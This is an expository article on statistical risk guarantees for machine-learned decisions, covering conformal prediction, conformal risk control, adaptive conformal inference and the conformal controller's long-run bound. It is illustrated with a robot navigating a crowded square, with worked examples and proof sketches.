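# Risk guarantees for learned decisions when the data are not i.i.d. or are chosen by an adversary

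## Decisions, losses and calibration on exchangeable data

Many automated systems act on the predictions of machine-learned models. A delivery robot, for example, steers using a forecast of where pedestrians will walk, and a trading program buys based on a forecast of prices. These forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the models are usually too complicated for anyone to work out in advance how wrong they will be. A risk guarantee is a proven upper limit on the average harm that the system's decisions do, and it holds however good or bad the model is.

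Such guarantees differ in what they assume about the data. The older ones belong to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, and they require future cases to resemble past ones in a precise sense called exchangeability. Some newer ones hold for any sequence of events, including one that an opponent picks to do damage. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) sets out the central example, a framework in which a system becomes more or less cautious after each loss it observes. The newer methods use the vocabulary of the older ones but were developed to avoid their reliance on exchangeability.

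### A robot crossing a square

For example, a robot might cross a busy square many times a day. A learned predictor uses pedestrians' recent tracks to forecast their positions over the next few seconds, and a planner uses the forecast to pick a path among them.

The *decision rule* is the function that turns everything the robot observes, including predictions, into an action, which here is a path. There is a family of such rules, one for each value of a number λ, the *control variable*. A larger λ makes the robot more aggressive. For example, if the planner keeps a margin of 3 − λ metres around every predicted position, the robot stays two metres clear at λ = 1, passes half a metre away at λ = 2.5, and does not set out at λ = 0.

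Where the pedestrians really go becomes known only afterwards. The *loss* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how badly one decision turned out. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, a navigation system that they tried on a four-legged robot, use a loss that suits the square. They measure the gap between the robot's edge and the nearest pedestrian's, and record a 1 if it is smaller than the required clearance and a 0 otherwise. They do this at every time step. For a whole crossing, let the loss be 1 if the robot breaches the clearance at any point and 0 if it never does. (A graded loss, such as the share of the crossing spent too close to someone, would serve equally well.)

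*Risk* is average loss, and the average can be taken in two ways. The expected risk is an average over a probability distribution, the loss to expect from the next crossing before anything about it is known. The realised average loss is the mean over the crossings that took place. The older theory bounds the expected risk. The user sets the *target level* ε, the average loss they will accept; ε = 0.05 means tolerating a breach in one crossing out of twenty. The task is to find the largest λ that meets the target, since λ = 0 would meet any target but the robot would never deliver anything.

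### Exchangeable data

The operator chooses λ using a record of past crossings, the calibration data, and needs some reason to think that the next crossing will be like them. The usual assumption is that the crossings are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed distribution and none affects another. Conformal methods need only the slightly weaker assumption that the crossings are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

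I.i.d. data are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card changes the odds for the next. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an exchangeable example that is neither i.i.d. nor a deal from a shuffled pack: two outcomes, each 0 or 1, where the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two outcomes leaves these probabilities unchanged, yet the outcomes are dependent, since after a 0 in first place, a 1 is three times as likely as another 0. Exchangeability rules out a trend. If the square fills up as spring turns to summer, the later crossings differ systematically from the earlier ones, so their order carries information.

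Statisticians call conformal guarantees *distribution-free*, meaning that they hold at any sample size and for every distribution the data might follow, without assuming a bell curve or smoothness. They still require the calibration data and the new case to be exchangeable with one another.

### Prediction sets and the rank argument

A *prediction set* allows for a predictor's mistakes by replacing its single prediction with a set of possible outcomes. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome or, for one future case, the probability that it will. *Split conformal prediction*, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses any predictor to build sets with guaranteed coverage.

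The operator splits the recorded data in two and trains the predictor on one part. The other part holds n calibration cases, and the operator scores each by how wrong the prediction was. For pedestrians, a natural score is the distance between predicted and true position, as in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025). The operator then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. With 100 cases and ε = 0.05, that product is 95.95, so the operator takes the 96th score. If that score is 0.8 metres, the prediction set for the next pedestrian is a disc of radius 0.8 metres around the predicted position.

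This gives 95 per cent coverage because the same fixed predictor produced all 101 scores, the 100 old ones and the new pedestrian's, from exchangeable cases. Every ordering of the scores is therefore equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks. The disc covers the pedestrian whenever that rank is among the lowest 96, which happens with probability 96/101, or 95.05 per cent (ties can only raise it). This holds however good or bad the predictor is. A poor predictor produces large scores and therefore large discs, which cover the truth just as often but are less useful.

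*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies the method to four pedestrians at an intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 2,600 recorded trajectories: 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. A planned path is safe only if the discs cover the pedestrians at all its time steps at once, so the method divides an error allowance of 0.05 among 30 steps, leaving 1/600 for each. By the ranking rule, every radius is then the second-largest of 1,500 observed errors. The discs are therefore large, and the planner has to steer around them even where the pedestrian inside poses no danger. Lekeufack and colleagues consider simultaneous coverage excessive for many decision systems and propose calibrating the decisions instead.

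### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the rank argument from coverage to other losses. In the square, the operator replays each of the n calibration crossings at every setting of λ and notes the loss Lᵢ(λ) that crossing i would have produced. The rule is to take the largest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / n ≤ ε − (1 − ε)/n.

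The expected loss on the next crossing is then at most ε. (In the original paper a larger λ means more caution, so the rule there takes the smallest λ that qualifies.)

With n = 100 and ε = 0.05 the threshold is 0.05 − 0.0095 = 0.0405. Suppose the replays come out like this:

| λ | Margin (metres) | Breaches in 100 crossings | Average loss | At most 0.0405? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.01 | yes |
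| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.02 | yes |
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.04 | yes |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.05 | no |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 0.13 | no |

The operator picks λ = 1.8 from these settings. The setting λ = 2.0 fails even though its average exactly equals the target, because the condition is equivalent to (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. The rule assigns the unseen crossing the worst possible loss, 1, and requires the average over all 101 crossings to be within the target. Four breaches give 5/101, or 0.0495, which passes. Five give 6/101, or 0.0594, which fails. The correction shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 crossings the threshold is 0.04905. With 19 crossings the threshold is exactly zero, and with fewer than 19 no setting can qualify, so the robot has to stay at λ = 0.

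The proof compares the operator's choice, λ̂, with the choice λ′ of someone who can also see the new crossing. This person picks the largest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most ε. Every setting that passes the operator's test also passes this one, because the operator has already assigned the new crossing the maximum loss. So λ̂ is no larger than λ′. If the loss never falls as λ rises, the new crossing's loss at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′. The value of λ′ depends on the set of n + 1 crossings but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new crossing is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss at λ′, which is at most ε.

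Besides exchangeability, the proof requires a bounded loss, a technical continuity condition and a most cautious setting that meets the target in every case. A robot that can stay at the kerb satisfies the last condition. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the method to build controllers from requirements written in ordinary language, also states this condition explicitly.

The condition that the loss must rise with λ is easier to violate. A timid robot may take a long detour and spend more time in the crowd, so that it breaches the clearance at λ = 0.5 on a crossing where it would not have done so at λ = 1.5. Without the condition, the guarantee can fail almost completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with a construction in which a bad setting passes calibration by luck. Suppose the loss at every setting except the safest is an independent fair coin flip, either 0 or 1. With 19 calibration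 cases, any one of these settings has zero loss on all of them with probability 1 in 524,288. Among five million settings, at least one will almost certainly do so. The rule will select such a setting, which will then fail on the next case with probability one half. With a coin biased towards failure and enough settings, the expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one case must hardly change the risk of the setting that the rule selects. Losses that rise with λ meet this requirement automatically. For other bounded losses, with i.i.d. data and a finite grid of settings, the guarantee allows the risk to exceed ε by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A blunter remedy is to replace the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that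 setting or any more cautious one. This ensures that the loss rises with λ, but it can make the robot needlessly cautious.

In practice the bound is fairly tight. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of polyp pixels that an image model misses, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.1. The average risk was 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, which make the data exchangeable by design. The gap is wider with less data. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) measured a risk of 14.21 per cent against a target of 15 per cent in an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases. Their refinement raises the risk to 14.95 per cent and is valid under the same exchangeability assumption.

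The expectation in the guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration data, so an operator with an unlucky sample can have a long-run average loss above ε. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that, for i.i.d. data, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. The same result applies to the square, because each crossing's 0-or-1 loss rises with λ and so switches from 0 to 1 at a single value, which serves as the crossing's score. With 100 crossings and ε = 0.05, the long-run breach rate averages 4.95 per cent, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in eleven leads to a rate above 8 per cent. More calibration data narrow this spread, as long as the data stay i.i.d.

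### When the crowd doubles

More calibration data from the old square cannot correct for a later change in the square itself. Suppose that the operator calibrated well and that λ = 1.8 gives a breach in exactly 5 per cent of crossings. Then a new railway station opens and the crowd doubles. If the new crowd acts as two crowds of the old size, each independently leaving the robot a clean crossing with probability 0.95, the whole crossing is clean with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The breach rate is now 9.75 per cent, nearly twice the target, and it stays there because the method does not adjust λ after calibration. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the predictor stays as accurate as before. If people dodging one another are harder to forecast, and each half of the crowd leaves a clean crossing with probability only 0.9, the breach rate is 19 per cent.

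This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumption no longer holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for data that are not exchangeable. It is ε plus the sum of the total variation distances between the distribution of each calibration case and that of the new case. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If each of 100 calibration crossings is at a distance of just 0.01 from the new one, the bound is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

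Changes of this kind are common in robotics. Robots trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) are known to do worse in crowds unlike those they trained on. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes up this problem and tests for changes in walking speed, in behaviour and from single walkers to groups. Guo and colleagues point out that prediction errors shift as the crowd and surroundings change, and that standard split conformal calibration is not designed to track these shifts.

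The robot's own actions can also break exchangeability. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* that data from a controlled system are not exchangeable, because each state depends on earlier states and actions. People also react to the robot, so a recording made when it kept two metres away does not show what the same pedestrians would have done had it come within one metre. The replay behind the table above needs that information. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) generate the missing data in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* with a simulator of human movement, conditioned on the robot's planned path. The quality of the calibration then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces people's reactions.

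*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists the reliance on exchangeability as a limitation of the original method, and corrections exist for drift that is limited or known. An operator could also keep adjusting λ based on the losses the robot incurs, instead of leaving it fixed. But the proofs for coverage and for risk both require that the new case be equally likely to hold any place among the old ones, which is no longer true once the order of events matters. It remains to be seen whether anything can be proved about the robot's losses without assuming how tomorrow's crowd relates to today's.

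## What a guarantee for every possible sequence says

Such a proof exists, but it covers only the average over many crossings, not any single one. To guarantee tomorrow's crossing with no assumption about the crowd, the robot would have to stay at the kerb, because some possible crowd would step into any path the planner picked. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) makes the same point about prediction sets. Without exchangeability, only a set that contains every possible outcome is sure to cover the next one, but a forecaster can still aim for coverage on average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this average coverage a weaker guarantee for data that may shift abruptly, by any amount and without warning.

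### The order of events in a round

Let each crossing be one round, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the framework of Lekeufack and colleagues, a round has four steps:

1. The robot observes xₜ, which includes its own position, the layout of the square and the predictor's forecasts.
2. It applies the decision rule at the current setting λₜ and commits itself to an action.
3. It learns the outcome yₜ, which is where the pedestrians really went.
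4. It suffers a loss ℓₜ, which depends on the action and the outcome.

The robot can then change λ before the next round. The operator can also retrain the predictor or replace the planner between rounds, because the framework allows a different family of decision rules for each one. The robot uses no separate calibration data, since it learns from the losses it incurs as it works.

### The bound

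The long-run bound of Lekeufack and colleagues applies to every sequence of observations and outcomes:

(total loss over the first T rounds) / T ≤ ε + C·h(T)/T

Here C is a constant, and h(T) is any function that grows more slowly than T, such as √T or a fixed number. The last term therefore shrinks to zero as T grows.

Suppose that ε = 0.05 and that C·h(T) equals 20 for every T. Multiplying both sides of the bound by T then limits the number of breaches in the first T crossings to 0.05T + 20, where the 20 extra breaches are a total for the robot's whole working life. The limit is 25 breaches in the first 100 crossings (25 per cent), 70 in the first 1,000 (7 per cent) and 520 in the first 10,000 (5.2 per cent).

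Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved an early bound of this kind for prediction sets. It limits how far the miss rate, the share of rounds on which the set misses the outcome, can be above or below the target. They tried the method on stock-market volatility with a target of 10 per cent. With their starting value and step size (how far the procedure moves its setting after each round), the miss rate after T trading days is within 181/T of the target. The theorem therefore guarantees a miss rate of 11 per cent or less only after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years.

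Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, and the results were much better than this worst case. Coverage stayed within the range expected from independent draws with a 90 per cent chance of success, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a method with a fixed setting failed.

The bound states that there is a procedure and a constant C such that the inequality holds for every sequence and every T. This is a strong claim because "there is" comes before "for every", so the designer has to fix the procedure and C before the sequence begins.

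If λ could be chosen to suit the sequence, the claim would be easy to meet and of little use. For almost any sequence of crowds, some setting of λ would have kept breaches below 5 per cent, but the operator could identify it only afterwards. Letting only C depend on the sequence would also weaken the claim. The average would still eventually come down to the target, but the allowance might be 20 breaches on one sequence and 20 million on another, and the operator could not tell which applied.

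T comes last so that the bound holds after every round, not just after one known in advance. In the example, the robot could breach on each of its first 70 crossings and still meet a bound for T = 1,000 alone. The bound at T = 22 rules this out because it allows only 21 breaches by round 22.

The inequality does not involve probability. The left-hand side is the realised average loss, which anyone can calculate from the robot's log, and the right-hand side contains no expected value or confidence level. If the crowds do follow some distribution, the bound holds for every sequence that distribution could produce. This reasoning comes from online learning, the study of procedures that make predictions in sequence and learn from each result. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, explain that guarantees in that field typically apply to an individual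 sequence, which can be entirely arbitrary.

### Sequences fixed in advance and adaptive adversaries

The source of an arbitrary sequence is called an *oblivious* adversary if it ignores what the system does, so the whole sequence can be treated as fixed before the first round. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each observation after seeing the system's earlier decisions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious case, since a forecast does not change the weather, and competition in the stock market as an example of the adaptive case, since other agents can watch a trader and respond. In the square, an adaptive adversary might be a group of teenagers who notice that the robot takes more risks after a few quiet crossings and wait until then to jump out.

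Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, study prediction sets against an adaptive adversary. In each round, the adversary knows everything that has happened so far and may know how the forecaster scores errors. It chooses a probability distribution for the next case. The forecaster then sees that case's features and picks a set before learning the true label. The adversary can exploit patterns in how the forecaster picks sets, but it must choose the distribution before it sees the new set.

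For a deterministic system, a bound that covers every fixed sequence also covers adaptive adversaries. Suppose that after the teenagers have finished, the operator replays a recording of their movements to an identical robot. The second robot receives the same observations, makes the same decisions and suffers the same losses. The recording is a fixed sequence, so the bound applies to the second robot's losses and therefore to the first's. This argument does not carry over directly to a system that makes random choices, because the second robot might choose differently. Bastani and colleagues allow their forecaster to randomise, so they prove a bound that holds with high probability over the course of the interaction, whatever strategy the adversary uses.

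### Doing without a world model

A *world model* describes how observations arise and how they respond to the system's actions. For the square, it might specify how fast people walk, how often they turn and whether they give way to a robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with proven safety properties, requires a world model that describes what would happen as a result of a given output. The i.i.d. assumption is itself a very simple world model, in which each crowd comes from one fixed distribution and never reacts to the robot.

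Lekeufack and colleagues claim low risk "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever". Their robot still uses a learned model to predict what pedestrians will do, and a good model lets it cross more often for the same number of breaches. But the proof does not assume that the predictions are accurate, and it would hold even if they were replaced with random numbers.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. Level 0, the lowest, has no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 5, the highest, also has no world model, because the safety requirement must hold in every possible world. The long-run bound resembles Level 5 in form, since it covers every sequence.

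Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that without a model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, whereas safety usually depends on what the outputs cause. In conformal decision theory, the robot avoids this difficulty by measuring any breach after it happens and adjusting, so it does not need to predict whether a path will cause one. Some harm therefore has to happen before the system can respond. The proof also requires a fallback that is safe however people behave, which is arguably itself an assumption about the world.

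### Four other kinds of guarantee

Several other guarantees are easy to confuse with the long-run bound. The table gives an example of each for the robot.

| Guarantee | Example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run bound | In its first 10,000 crossings, the robot will breach the clearance at most 520 times, whoever is in the square. | A safe fallback, a bounded loss and a report of each loss |
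| Bound on the expected loss of the next decision | The chance of a breach on the next crossing is at most 5 per cent. | Exchangeable crossings |
| Bound with high probability over calibration data | At least nine calibration sets in ten lead to a long-run breach rate of 8 per cent or less. | I.i.d. crossings |
| Low regret | Counting delays as well as breaches, the robot does almost as well as the best single margin would have done. | A bounded loss, often of a convenient shape |
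| Proof of safety inside a model | If nobody walks faster than two metres a second, the robot will never hit anyone while moving. | An accurate model |

Conformal risk control bounds the expected loss of the next decision, and Lekeufack and colleagues include a version of it for exchangeable data. Such a bound can hold in every round even when the realised average loss is far above it. Suppose a robot has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the factory with a hidden fault that makes it breach on every crossing, and that without the fault it never breaches. Before anyone knows whether the robot is faulty, the expected loss on each crossing is 0.05, but the realised average will be either 0 or 1. The long-run bound rules out an average of 1, because it limits breaches on every sequence. But it allows a particular crossing to be certain to fail, provided that the robot has enough crossings without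 a breach to offset it.

**High probability over calibration data.** A high-probability bound limits how often an unlucky calibration sample leads to a λ that is too aggressive. Such bounds are called PAC-style, for "probably approximately correct". *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) contrasts them with guarantees that average over the calibration set. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) bounds the effect of the sample for i.i.d. data without ties. In round t, the average gap between the target and the true coverage, given the past data, is at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t. That bound is about 6 percentage points at round 100 and 1.7 at round 1,000.

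**Regret** is the total loss suffered minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. It is low if this difference, divided by the number of rounds T, shrinks to zero as T grows. Like the long-run bound, a regret bound can hold for every sequence, but it limits the loss only relative to that fixed choice. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes an adversary that watches the player's first action and, if it is a particular one, assigns the maximum loss to every action in every later round. The player still has zero regret, because after that first action no other action would have done better.

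A loss that counted only breaches would also be a poor choice for measuring regret. The best fixed choice in hindsight would be never to leave the kerb, so low regret would require the robot to stay there nearly all the time. For prediction sets, researchers use a loss that penalises sets for being too large as well as too small, but low regret on that loss still does not guarantee coverage.

Ramalingam and colleagues prove this with a forecaster whose target is 50 per cent coverage. In terms of discs around pedestrians, the radius needed to reach the pedestrian is 0.5 metres in odd rounds and 1 metre in even rounds, and the forecaster chooses 0.4 and 0.9. At a 50 per cent target, the loss is proportional to the error in the radius. The forecaster's radius is always 0.1 metres too small, while the best fixed radius is wrong by 0.25 metres on average. The forecaster therefore has negative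 regret, yet its discs never contain the pedestrian.

Meeting a condition on the average doesn't guarantee low regret either. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani consider a procedure that alternates between overshooting and undershooting the right value. Its errors cancel out, so it meets the condition, but it never gets closer to the right value and its regret keeps growing. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) use a stricter form of regret, which replaces the loss in each round with the straight line that touches it at the chosen setting. If a procedure keeps this regret low enough, its coverage approaches the target, even when the errors it has to cover grow as fast as a power of t.

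A proof that a plan is safe inside a model of the world can rule out even a single collision, which no bound on an average can do. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that predict well and can be analysed formally. But errors in the model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 30, that bound is only 74 per cent.

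### Meeting the bound without looking

A robot with no camera and no predictor can meet the long-run bound for ε = 0.05 on every sequence. It stays at the kerb in nineteen rounds out of twenty and drives straight across at full speed in every twentieth. After T rounds it has breached the clearance at most T/20 times, so it does not need the extra term C·h(T)/T. Judged by the bound alone, it is better than a robot that has to learn from its mistakes. But it makes only five deliveries in every hundred rounds, and it may hit someone on each crossing.

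The same trick works for prediction sets. If the target is 90 per cent coverage, a forecaster can give the full set of possible outcomes in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. The full set always contains the true outcome and the empty set never does, so coverage approaches 90 per cent as T grows. Bastani and colleagues call this "cheating". The forecaster needs the empty sets only because the target is two-sided, and giving the full set in every round would overshoot it. Checking coverage over shorter windows does not reveal the trick either, because coverage is exactly 90 per cent in every run of ten rounds.

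Other measures do expose it. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows that the regret of a forecaster of this type grows in proportion to T. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish the gap between average coverage and the target from the average gap in individual rounds. The first is zero here because average coverage is exactly 90 per cent, the target. In a single round, however, coverage is either 100 per cent, which is 10 points too high, or 0 per cent, which is 90 points too low. These gaps average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points.

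Guarantees for exchangeable data have the same weakness. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a method that ignores its training data and returns the full set with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise, so it covers the next outcome with probability exactly 0.9. This weakness therefore comes from requiring only coverage, not from allowing an adversary.

The long-run bound certifies only a frequency. It doesn't show that the system has learned anything about pedestrians or that its decisions are useful, and Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that they don't guarantee utility. Researchers who want more must add a second requirement. Bastani and colleagues require the right coverage separately among the rounds in which the forecaster used the same threshold. The cheating forecaster fails this test because its coverage is 100 per cent on its full sets and zero on its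 empty ones. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* adds the requirement that the sets be, on average, nearly as small as the best fixed interval in hindsight.

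## The conformal controller and the proof of its bound

A robot can meet the long-run bound without reacting to losses, by driving across on every twentieth round whether or not someone is in the way. The conformal controller of Lekeufack and colleagues meets it by lowering λ a little after a high loss and raising it a little after a low one. Gibbs and Candès used the same correction for prediction sets in 2021, and their version is easier to start with.

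### Adaptive conformal inference

For 90 per cent coverage, split conformal prediction sets the radius of its discs at roughly the 90th percentile of past prediction errors. Gibbs and Candès keep this construction but let the percentile move. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), uses the 1 − λₜ quantile of the errors in round t, so a larger λ gives a smaller and more aggressive set. After each round the method applies the update

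λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it.

The stock-market experiment used a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, so a miss lowers λ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. If λ starts at 0.1, one miss moves the method from the 90th percentile of recent errors to the 90.45th. Nine hits cancel one miss, so λ holds steady over time only if the sets miss one outcome in ten.

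If λ drops below 0, which takes 23 misses in a row from that start, ACI outputs the set of all possible outcomes. That set cannot miss, so λ has to rise. If λ climbs above 1, ACI outputs the empty set, which always misses, so λ has to fall. It follows that λ never leaves the range from −η to 1 + η, and from this Gibbs and Candès derive

|miss rate over T rounds − ε| ≤ (max(λ₁, 1 − λ₁) + η)/(ηT).

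With λ₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the right-hand side is the 181/T quoted earlier for the stock-market test. It shrinks as T grows, regardless of the data.

### What later versions changed

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the update from misses to any bounded loss. Their procedure adjusts a number that sets the size of the prediction set. It requires that the largest sets have a loss below the target and the empty set a loss above it. They tested it on a model that estimates the depth of each pixel in a colour image of a road. The loss was the share of pixels whose interval missed the true depth, with a target of 20 per cent. Over 2,000 test frames, the intervals covered the true depth for 80.00 per cent of pixels but averaged 18 metres in length.

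*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, by Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, adapts a standard controller from control engineering to prediction sets. The controller combines responses to the latest error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and where the error is heading (derivative). The proportional part adjusts the disc's radius directly instead of the percentile, so a run of misses widens the disc steadily but never makes it infinite. If no error score exceeds b in absolute value, the miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target, and the user does not need to know b.

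The integral part depends on how far the running total of misses exceeds the target. When this excess reaches a set limit, the correction becomes large enough to cover anything, so this part works even if the errors have no upper limit. The limit can grow with time, but only more slowly than T, like the h(T) in the long-run bound. A second model that forecasts the next error replaces the derivative part. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the combination on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target coverage of 80 per cent. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control missed in 8 weeks out of 10, and the corrected version missed in 3. Most of the gain came from the second model, which could learn from the ensemble's errors in other states. Guo and colleagues use the proportional and integral parts in their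 navigation system.

The best step size depends on how fast the data shift, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of ACI in parallel, each with its own step size. They pick one at random, with higher probability for copies that have done well recently. Because old results count for less, the method can switch to a larger step soon after an abrupt change.

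Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) shrink the step over time in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. They prove that with a constant step, even on i.i.d. data with a fixed predictor, average coverage is correct but the coverage of the current set hits both 0 and 100 per cent infinitely often. With steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the correct value.

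Shrinking the step weakens the guarantee for arbitrary sequences. If error scores lie between 0 and B, the gap between average coverage and the target after T rounds is at most (B + first step)/(latest step × T). With B = 1 and a constant step of 0.1, the gap after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.011. If the step starts at 0.1 and shrinks as 1/t^0.6, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.69, which is nearly useless, and it takes a million rounds to fall to 0.044. A user who suspects a sudden shift can raise the step again, and the guarantee still holds if such resets are rare enough.

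### The controller's update

Lekeufack and colleagues apply the correction to decisions. The control variable λ now selects a decision rule, and the loss ℓₜ takes the place of the miss:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

Suppose that ε = 0.1, η = 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5, and that the first three losses are 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Round | λ | Loss | ε − loss | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.01 | 0.51 |
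| 2 | 0.51 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.04 | 0.38 |

The controller stores one number and does one line of arithmetic per round. It doesn't need to know what the loss would have been at other settings, whereas conformal risk control needs this for every calibration case. The loss doesn't have to rise with λ either. This matters for decisions because the expected loss need not move in one direction when the parameter governs a system's actions, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out. The timid robot's long detour is therefore a problem for conformal risk control but not for the controller.

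ACI can also be interpreted as gradient descent on a loss that penalises sets for being too large or too small. Lekeufack and colleagues note that no such loss generally exists for arbitrary decision rules. Their proof works directly with the sum of the updates.

### Summing the updates

After T rounds, λ equals its starting value plus all the changes. The changes add up to η times (εT − total loss). Rearranging gives

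average loss = ε + (first λ − last λ)/(ηT),

where the last λ is the value after the T-th update. In the trace, the average loss is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.1 + (0.5 − 0.38)/(0.1 × 3) = 0.1 + 0.4, which is also 0.5.

This equality is exact and holds for any losses, including those of a system with no safe setting. The excess loss, which is the total loss minus the amount the target allows, equals the distance λ has fallen divided by η. In the trace, λ has fallen by 0.12, so the excess is 1.2, which matches the total loss of 1.5 minus the allowed 0.3. For the average loss to stay above ε by a fixed amount forever, λ would have to keep falling at a steady rate, and the rest of the proof shows that it cannot.

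In their work on gradient equilibrium, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same equality for gradient descent with a constant step size η on any sequence of loss functions. The average gradient equals (first setting − last setting)/(ηT), so it tends to zero exactly when the setting grows more slowly than T. To ensure this, they look for losses whose negative gradient, the direction of each update, points back towards the origin once the setting is far enough away. The conformal controller needs this pull in one direction only, since an average loss below the target is acceptable.

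### Eventual safety and the floor under λ

The restoring force comes from a condition on the decision rules. A family of decision rules is *eventually safe* if there are a setting, the safe λ, a loss level, ε_safe, and a whole number K of at least 1 such that the following holds for every window of K consecutive rounds and for everything that could happen in them:

if λ is at or below the safe λ in all K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε_safe.

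The theorem also requires ε_safe to be no higher than the target ε. For the robot that stays at the kerb when λ is 0 or less, the safe λ is 0, ε_safe is 0 and K is 1. Prediction sets meet the condition easily, because the set of all outcomes always contains the true one. For other systems, we can't tell whether a safe setting exists without knowing the particular system.

Suppose K = 1. Whenever λ is at or below the safe λ, the next loss is at most ε, so the next update cannot lower λ. An update can therefore lower λ only from above the safe λ, and it moves λ by at most η because the loss and the target both lie between 0 and 1. So λ never falls below the safe λ minus η.

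For general K, the floor is the safe λ minus Kη. Suppose λ goes below it, and take the first round in which this happens.

1. One round earlier λ was at most η higher, two rounds earlier at most 2η higher, and so on. In each of the K rounds before the drop, λ was therefore below the safe λ.
2. By eventual safety, the average loss over those K rounds was at most ε. Their K updates add up to zero or more, so λ is at least as high after them as it was before them.
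3. Before them, λ had not yet gone below the floor, because the drop was the first. So λ cannot be below the floor afterwards, which contradicts the assumption.

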